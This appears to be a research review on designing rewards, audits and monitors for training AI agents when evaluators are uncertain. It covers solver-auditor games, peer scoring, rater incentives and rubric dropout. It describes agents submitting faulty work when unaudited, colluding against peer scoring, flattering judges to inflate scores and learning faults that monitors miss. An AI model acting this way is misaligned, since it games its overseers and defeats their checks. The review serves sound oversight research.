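| Which actions to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Any reward for each action | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor with full control over rewards chooses *−2(b − w)a*. This replaces the strong agent's bias *b* with the monitor's own bias *w*, so the human always loses *w²*. The human should therefore give the monitor more control when the strong agent is more likely to be biased. In this example, letting the monitor choose the rewards is best if the chance of a 0.3 bias is above about 12%, and simple approval is best if it is below about 9%.

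The human can get *a = θ* without knowing either bias, as long as the monitor's bias has a known limit. The monitor must choose from a menu that has one reward schedule for each possible bias, *b̂*, of the strong agent. Within the normal range of actions, each schedule gives *−2b̂a*, which cancels a bias of *b̂*. The schedule also permits two extreme actions far outside that range, such as 1.8 and −0.8, and prohibits everything else. Bergemann and colleagues set the rewards for the extreme actions so that a strong agent whose real bias is *b̂* never gains from them. If the monitor understates the bias, the agent takes the high extreme in some states, and if the monitor overstates it, the agent takes the low one.

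Suppose the monitor has a bias of 0.1 and understates the strong agent's bias by 0.1. The agent then chooses the monitor's favourite action, *θ + 0.1*, whenever *θ* is below 0.9. Above 0.9, it chooses 1.8. The monitor's average loss is 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it picks the schedule for the agent's real bias. Smaller lies also increase the monitor's average loss, so it chooses the correct schedule and the human loses nothing.

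The menu protects the human from the monitor's bias but not from its mistakes. If an honest monitor underestimates the strong agent's bias by 0.1, the agent takes the action 1.8 in a tenth of states, and the human loses about 0.081 on average, almost as much as from imposing the action 0.5 every time. With an ordinary linear reward, the human would lose only 0.010 from the same mistake. The first-best result therefore requires a monitor that measures the bias almost perfectly, which an uncertain evaluator can't be expected to do.

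### Using agents to check each other

When several agents have related information, the principal can score each agent's report against the others' reports. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, each of two agents privately observes H or L. If the state is 1, both see H, and if it is 0, one sees H and the other sees L. The two states are equally likely, so an agent that sees H thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also saw H, while an agent that sees L is certain that the other saw H.

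The principal turns each agent's report into a prediction of the other agent's report and scores that prediction with a rule like the Brier score. An agent that saw H scores 5/9 on average if it reports H and 1/3 if it reports L. An agent that saw L averages 1 if it reports L and 7/9 if it reports H. In both cases, honesty is best if the other agent is honest. With large enough rewards, this method can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as agents of different types have different beliefs about each other.

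But honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, neither gains by changing its report, and the principal learns nothing. Bergemann and colleagues show only that the desired behaviour is one equilibrium, and leave collusion to later work. They cite encouraging experiments by Qiu and co-authors in which peer scoring recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost through deceptive training.

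Coupled rewards, by contrast, depend on the difference between two agents' actions. Suppose the agents have biases of 0.3 and −0.3, and the human knows that the biases are always opposite but doesn't know their values. The difference between the actions then reveals both biases, and the rewards can correct them. With one choice of rewards, the agents choose *θ* + 0.03 and *θ* − 0.03, and other choices bring them as close to *θ* as the human likes. But if the human is wrong and both agents have a bias of 0.3, their actions don't differ, so the same rewards correct nothing and both agents choose *θ* + 0.3. Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness when their members share an error.

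### What works if nobody learns the truth

A reward that depends on both the exact action and the true state can produce the ideal behaviour. An evaluator who never learns the state has fewer rewards to choose from.

| Method | Works without the truth? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for stated confidence | no | correct answers to the training questions |
| Confessions | partly | a judge that can verify an admission |
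| Caps on actions | yes | a rough idea of how biases vary with capability |
| Menu of rewards for a monitor | yes | a monitor that knows the agent's bias |
| Peer scoring | sometimes | known beliefs, and preferences that don't depend on the true state |
| Coupled rewards | yes | a known relationship between the agents' biases |

Peer scoring works without the truth in the example with H and L because both agents prefer the higher action whatever *θ* is. The general method adds a reward that cancels each agent's preferences. If those preferences depend on *θ*, as in the example with a steady bias, the reward has to depend on *θ* too.

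The theory also treats rewards as free and unlimited. Peer scoring needs very large rewards when beliefs are similar. If two types give the other agent a 70% and a 71% chance of having seen H, the gap in their average scores is only 0.0002, so the principal has to multiply the scores by 5,000 to offset a 1-point gain from lying. Some training methods can't use such large differences in reward. Under GRPO, if one answer in a group of eight receives a penalty and the others earn equal rewards, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 6 points or 600. This also undermines using huge penalties to make up for rare detection. Developers can enforce a prohibition by blocking the forbidden action, but only if they can recognise it.

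These methods also depend on people keeping to the terms they set. Once a test has shown that an agent is strong and biased, the human would like to tighten its cap from 0.71 to 0.6, but an agent that expected this would hide its strength. A developer would also want to stop the strong agent from taking the action 1.8, but the monitor's honesty depends on allowing it. Confessions similarly depend on the developer never lowering the reward for the work.

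The most important assumption is that the reward is added to preferences the agent already has. The reward *−2ba* works without the human knowing *θ* because the agent already wants its action to follow *θ*, and its preferred action is off only by a constant. Suppose instead that the agent wants only reward. If the reward depends only on the action, the same action gets the highest reward in every state, so the agent ignores *θ* and the human loses at least 0.083. If every action got the same reward, the agent could follow *θ* without losing any reward, but training would not reinforce doing so.

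Language models are probably somewhere in between, since they already have tendencies from earlier training when reward training begins. Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that models' choices become more consistent as the models grow, though they acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. If a model's answers mostly fit the facts but are too long, a length penalty can correct this without anyone checking the facts. But a reward that never depends on the facts can't give a model a tendency to get them right if it doesn't already have one.

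## How can the principal keep the evaluator honest and decide when to check?

A reward that depends on the facts needs an evaluator who checks them, but evaluators have their own incentives. In the speed-up example, the expected score of 6.6 relies on the evaluator's report that a rewrite has a 0.7 chance of being sound. A lazy evaluator could report 0.7 for every rewrite without running any, which would leave the agent no reason to write sound ones.

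If the evaluator overstates its confidence and reports 0.95, the pessimistic exponential reward (at β = 2) rises from 3.3 to 6.4. That is above the plain answer's 6, so the agent learns to give the rewrite, and the principal gets none of the caution it wanted from the rule. An evaluator with a stake in the result, such as a programmer who dislikes unfamiliar code, could report 0.5. The expected score would fall to 5, and the agent would stop offering rewrites.

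A proper scoring rule would encourage the evaluator to report honest probabilities, but the principal can apply the rule only to work whose true value it later learns. So the principal has to check some of the work itself and decide how much to check.

### Paying raters to pay attention

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies paid raters who may not be trying. In one version of its model, a rater thinks about a comparison with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If 90% of attentive raters would prefer an answer and θ is 0.5, only 70% of the recorded choices favour it. This carelessness looks like real disagreement, so a pessimistic reward could be lower for that answer as a result.

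The company mixes in some golden questions, whose answers it already knows, and uses them to estimate θ. It pays every rater a base wage and adds a bonus if the estimate passes a test. Raters in the model dislike risk, so the company has to pay more if careful raters might miss the bonus through bad luck. If they didn't mind risk, one golden question would be enough.

With *n* golden questions, the company's loss from not seeing the rater's effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). Going from 10 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5. If effort were fixed, the uncertainty about who passes would shrink much faster, at an exponential rate, but raters adjust their effort to the test. If the bonus requires 80% correct answers, a rater who guesses on 32% of the questions gets 84% right on average and passes a 25-question test about 80% of the time, so more care would still improve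 the rater's chances. With 1,000 questions, the same rater passes almost every time and could guess more while still being likely to pass. Longer tests therefore draw raters towards the threshold, where passes and failures are hardest to tell apart.

Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. They propose choosing the comparisons a reward model is most confident about, possibly with human experts filtering the list. On most of six datasets, the reward model agreed with the human labels on over 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most confident about.

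They then tested 90 raters on the recruitment site Prolific. Some golden questions were real comparisons, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the real comparisons were a better sign of poor accuracy on the remaining questions than mistakes on the instructions. The test shows that golden questions can identify careless raters, but it doesn't show how much a bonus improves their work.

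The principal can't detect overconfidence using only golden questions whose answers are certain, because a rater who is always certain gets them right. To test calibration, the principal also needs hard questions whose answers it learns later.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Attentive raters may still misreport because they care what the model learns. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two raters to show how misreporting can benefit a rater. Suppose one cares only about speed and the other only about readability. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on readability.

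If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns A. But the first rater can claim to dislike readability as much as they like speed. A then seems worth 0 to that rater and 0.5 in total, so the model learns B. The lie raises the first rater's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second rater's from 0.5 to 0.

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method can leave *k* raters with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average value. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. With ten raters, following one of them could give the group a tenth of the best possible average value.

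The result is a worst case, and it does not apply if the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. The principal can then use the median of the raters' weights for each feature. Suppose five raters give readability weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, so the model makes its code more readable. If the rater who gave −2 reports −200 instead, the average drops from 0.6 to −39, but the median stays at 1.

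In practice the principal has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The proposed method pessimistically judges each policy by the worst median that fits the data. Estimation errors leave raters some incentive to lie, but quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the bound on what they can gain by lying. The comparisons also have to cover all the policies the model might adopt, since a lie could steer it towards any of them.

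The median does not account for how much is at stake. If three raters have a weight of 1 and two have a weight of −10, the median is 1, which favours readable code, although the average is −3.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best policy as the number of raters and comparisons increases, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average.

### How much auditing deters the agent

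The principal can also check the agent's work directly. Suppose the agent knows that its rewrite is faulty and worth 1. The rewrite earns 6.6 if nobody audits it, and the plain answer earns 6. If the principal audits a share α of rewrites, always finds the fault and then gives a reward of *x*, the agent prefers the plain answer when

*(1 − α) × 6.6 + αx < 6*, or *x < 6.6 − 0.6/α*.

| Chance of an audit | A failed audit must earn less than |
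|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 0.6 |
| 5% | −5.4 |

When the chance of an audit is above about 11%, the principal can give the faulty rewrite its true value of 1, with no penalty. Below that, the penalty has to grow quickly as the chance falls, and GRPO would compress it.

If a rewrite that passes its audit still earns 6.6, the agent keeps submitting sound rewrites, and the principal's average rises from 6.6 to 8.1. Rewrites occur in 70% of cases and each has a 10% chance of being audited, so the principal audits 7% of requests. The gain of 1.5 points per request makes auditing worthwhile as long as each audit lowers the principal's payoff by less than about 21 points.

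If deterrence works and the evaluator then raises the unaudited reward from 6.6 to 9, the reward for a failed audit has to be below −21, instead of below 0.6, to keep deterrence working at a 10% chance of an audit. The principal can avoid this by keeping the unaudited reward at 6.6, which is still enough to make sound rewrites worth submitting.

### Why auditors stop looking

These figures depend on someone carrying out the audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which training shapes both the agent (called the solver) and an auditor.

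The solver earns *r_A* if an audit clears its work or nobody audits it, and *r_M* if an audit finds misbehaviour. Misbehaving also brings it an extra benefit, Ω. The auditor earns *r_catch* for each case of misbehaviour it catches, loses *r_fp* if it audits honest work, and pays *r_audit* for every audit. If the solver is honest with probability *p* and the auditor audits with probability *q*, then

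*solver's gain from honesty = q(r_A − r_M) − Ω*

*auditor's gain from an audit = r_catch − r_audit − p(r_catch + r_fp)*.

In the speed-up example, Ω is 0.6 and *r_A − r_M* is 6.6 − *x*, which gives the same thresholds as the table.

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for a catch, loses 2 for a false alarm and loses 1 for each audit. If half of the work is honest, an audit gains the auditor 3 points on average. If 95% is honest, an audit loses 2.4 points on average, so the auditor learns during training to stop auditing. The solver then gains by misbehaving again.

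The only equilibrium is for both sides to randomise, with

*p\* = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)* and *q\* = Ω / (r_A − r_M)*.

In the example, 75% of the work is honest. If failing an audit earns the solver 0.6, the auditor checks 10% of the work. Lowering that reward to −5.4 halves the auditing rate to 5%, but the share of honest work stays at 75% because *p\** depends only on the auditor's rewards. The political scientist George Tsebelis used a game of this kind in 1990 to argue that penalties have no impact on crime. To make 95% of the work honest, the principal would have to raise the auditor's reward for catching dishonest work from 10 to 58.

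Training may not settle at this equilibrium, since each side keeps reacting to the other. The principal would most like an honest solver that needs no auditing, but no fixed rewards in this model make that an equilibrium while misbehaviour has any benefit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Their controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models on it for a while, and measures the result by the principal's values. It then tends to pick sets that have worked well, while still trying those whose results are still uncertain.

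### Results with changing rewards

The experiments used a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. The principal valued a correct answer that the auditor left alone at 1, a caught error at 0.5, declining at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1.

| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all responses |
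|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, simple fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% |
| Both models, detailed fixed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

On a separate set of 400 problems, changing the rewards cut wrong programs from 84% under the simple fixed reward to 57%. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall. By the principal's own values, it did worse than the untrained model.

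Much of the improvement came from declining hard problems, and the auditor caught fewer errors than under the simple fixed reward. So the experiment is weak evidence that rewards that change keep an auditor looking for errors. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each method only once. They had reliable tests for every program, which a principal with an uncertain evaluator wouldn't have.

### When audits err

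Suppose a rewrite has a 10% chance of being audited, and an audit catches 80% of faulty rewrites and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The reward for a failed audit must now be below −0.9 to deter faulty rewrites. If it is below −53.4, the agent also stops submitting rewrites it knows are sound. An agent that can't tell which rewrites are faulty stops submitting any at about −12.8, even though its rewrites are worth more on average than the plain answer. The penalty should therefore be only a little harsher than deterrence requires.

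In the solver-auditor game, honest work can fail an audit too, so the deterrent depends on the difference between the rates at which dishonest and honest work fail. If 80% of dishonest work and 10% of honest work fail, audits have to be about 1.4 times as frequent as they would if they were perfect. No penalty deters a kind of fault that the audits always miss, and agents can learn to produce such faults, as they did when trained against monitors.

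Errors can also make the auditor check too often. Suppose a tenth of honest work gets a bad verdict, and the auditor earns the catch reward for every bad verdict. With the other costs unchanged, a catch reward above 28 makes auditing worthwhile even if all the work is honest. The reward of 58, which would produce 95% honesty if audits were perfect, would therefore lead the auditor to check everything.

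Agarwal and colleagues suggest, but don't test, keeping the auditor honest by having a more reliable and expensive judge review everything the auditor flags, plus a random share of what it doesn't. Neither the agent nor the auditor knows in advance which unflagged answers the judge will review, and both can lose reward when a review exposes a missed error. In the speed-up example, suppose the judge is accurate and reviews 10% of unflagged rewrites. If a rewrite that fails review earns less than 0.6, the agent has no reason to submit a faulty one, even if the auditor never flags anything.

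The principal has to correct for this selection when it estimates how much of the work is bad. Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers and the judge finds 60 of them bad. The judge also reviews 90 of the 900 unflagged answers and finds 9 bad. Each of those 9 represents ten unflagged answers, so the principal should estimate 60 + 90 = 150 bad answers, or 15% of the total. The rate among the reviewed answers alone, 36%, would be too high.

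### Hidden and random criteria

The principal can also keep secret what it will check. Students who don't know the exam questions have to study the whole syllabus. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this works better than a known pay formula. In its model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants some effort on both. With a known linear formula, the worker concentrates on the easier task. The employer can instead choose at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, without telling the worker which one applies.

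For example, suppose a worker has ten hours and earns 1.2 points per hour on the easy task and 1 on the hard one. If the reward is the total, the worker spends every hour on the easy task. If a coin toss instead decides which task counts, spending every hour on the easy task earns either 12 points or 0. A risk-averse worker who values a reward at its square root would spend about 5.5 hours on the easy task and 4.5 on the hard one. A worker who cares only about the average would still spend all ten on the easy task, because that averages 6 points and any split averages less.

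Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the formula works best in three settings:

- The worker's private preference between the tasks is weak.
- The worker is very averse to risk and the employer measures performance accurately.
- The measurement errors on the two tasks are small or closely correlated.

A known formula is better than a hidden one if the worker has no private information, hardly minds risk, or works for an employer who doesn't much need balance. Hidden formulas cost more because workers want compensation for the extra risk.

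Training normally maximises average reward, so a trained agent resembles the worker who doesn't mind risk. After enough gradings, it learns the average of the hidden rules. A developer could make it act as if it disliked risk by rewarding the square root of its points, but openly using the average of the two square roots every time would give the same incentive. Random audits work even if the agent doesn't mind risk, because they make the average reward for a faulty rewrite lower than the reward for the plain answer.

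The same reasoning applies to varying a judge's prompt at random. Suppose a flattering opening adds 5 points under one of ten wordings and nothing under the others. It would add 5 points every time if the developer always used the vulnerable wording, but only 0.5 on average if the wording were picked at random. The agent would still learn to use it unless it lowered the reward by more than 0.5 points in other ways. Scoring each answer under all ten wordings and averaging would create the same incentive with less noise, but would take ten times as many judge calls.

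Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step they dropped a random part of the rubric and used the same remaining criteria for every answer to a prompt. A stronger judge, never used in training, scored the models on other test sets with the full rubrics. The table gives its scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

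| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 16 points from its peak even with half the criteria dropped. For the smallest model, dropping half didn't change the medical score late in training.

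Yang and colleagues show that dropout only rescales an answer's average advantage if the advantage is measured before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The division can change the incentive. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth 5 points and five worth 1 point each. Answer A meets only the 5-point criterion, and answer B meets four of the others. With the full rubric, A wins 5 to 4, so its advantage in a group of two is always 1. If each step keeps three criteria at random, A wins only when the 5-point criterion is kept, which happens half the time, so its average advantage is zero. Dropout can therefore weaken the incentive to rely on a single criterion, although Yang and colleagues treat their similar explanation as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

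Their results also suggest using expensive checks to decide when to stop training. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. On the science questions, a model trained on the full rubric scored 67.5 at its peak, well above the late scores with dropout. A principal who stopped training based on occasional checks could have kept that model. The agent would also have had little chance to learn the stronger judge's mistakes, because that judge's scores would never have entered the reward.
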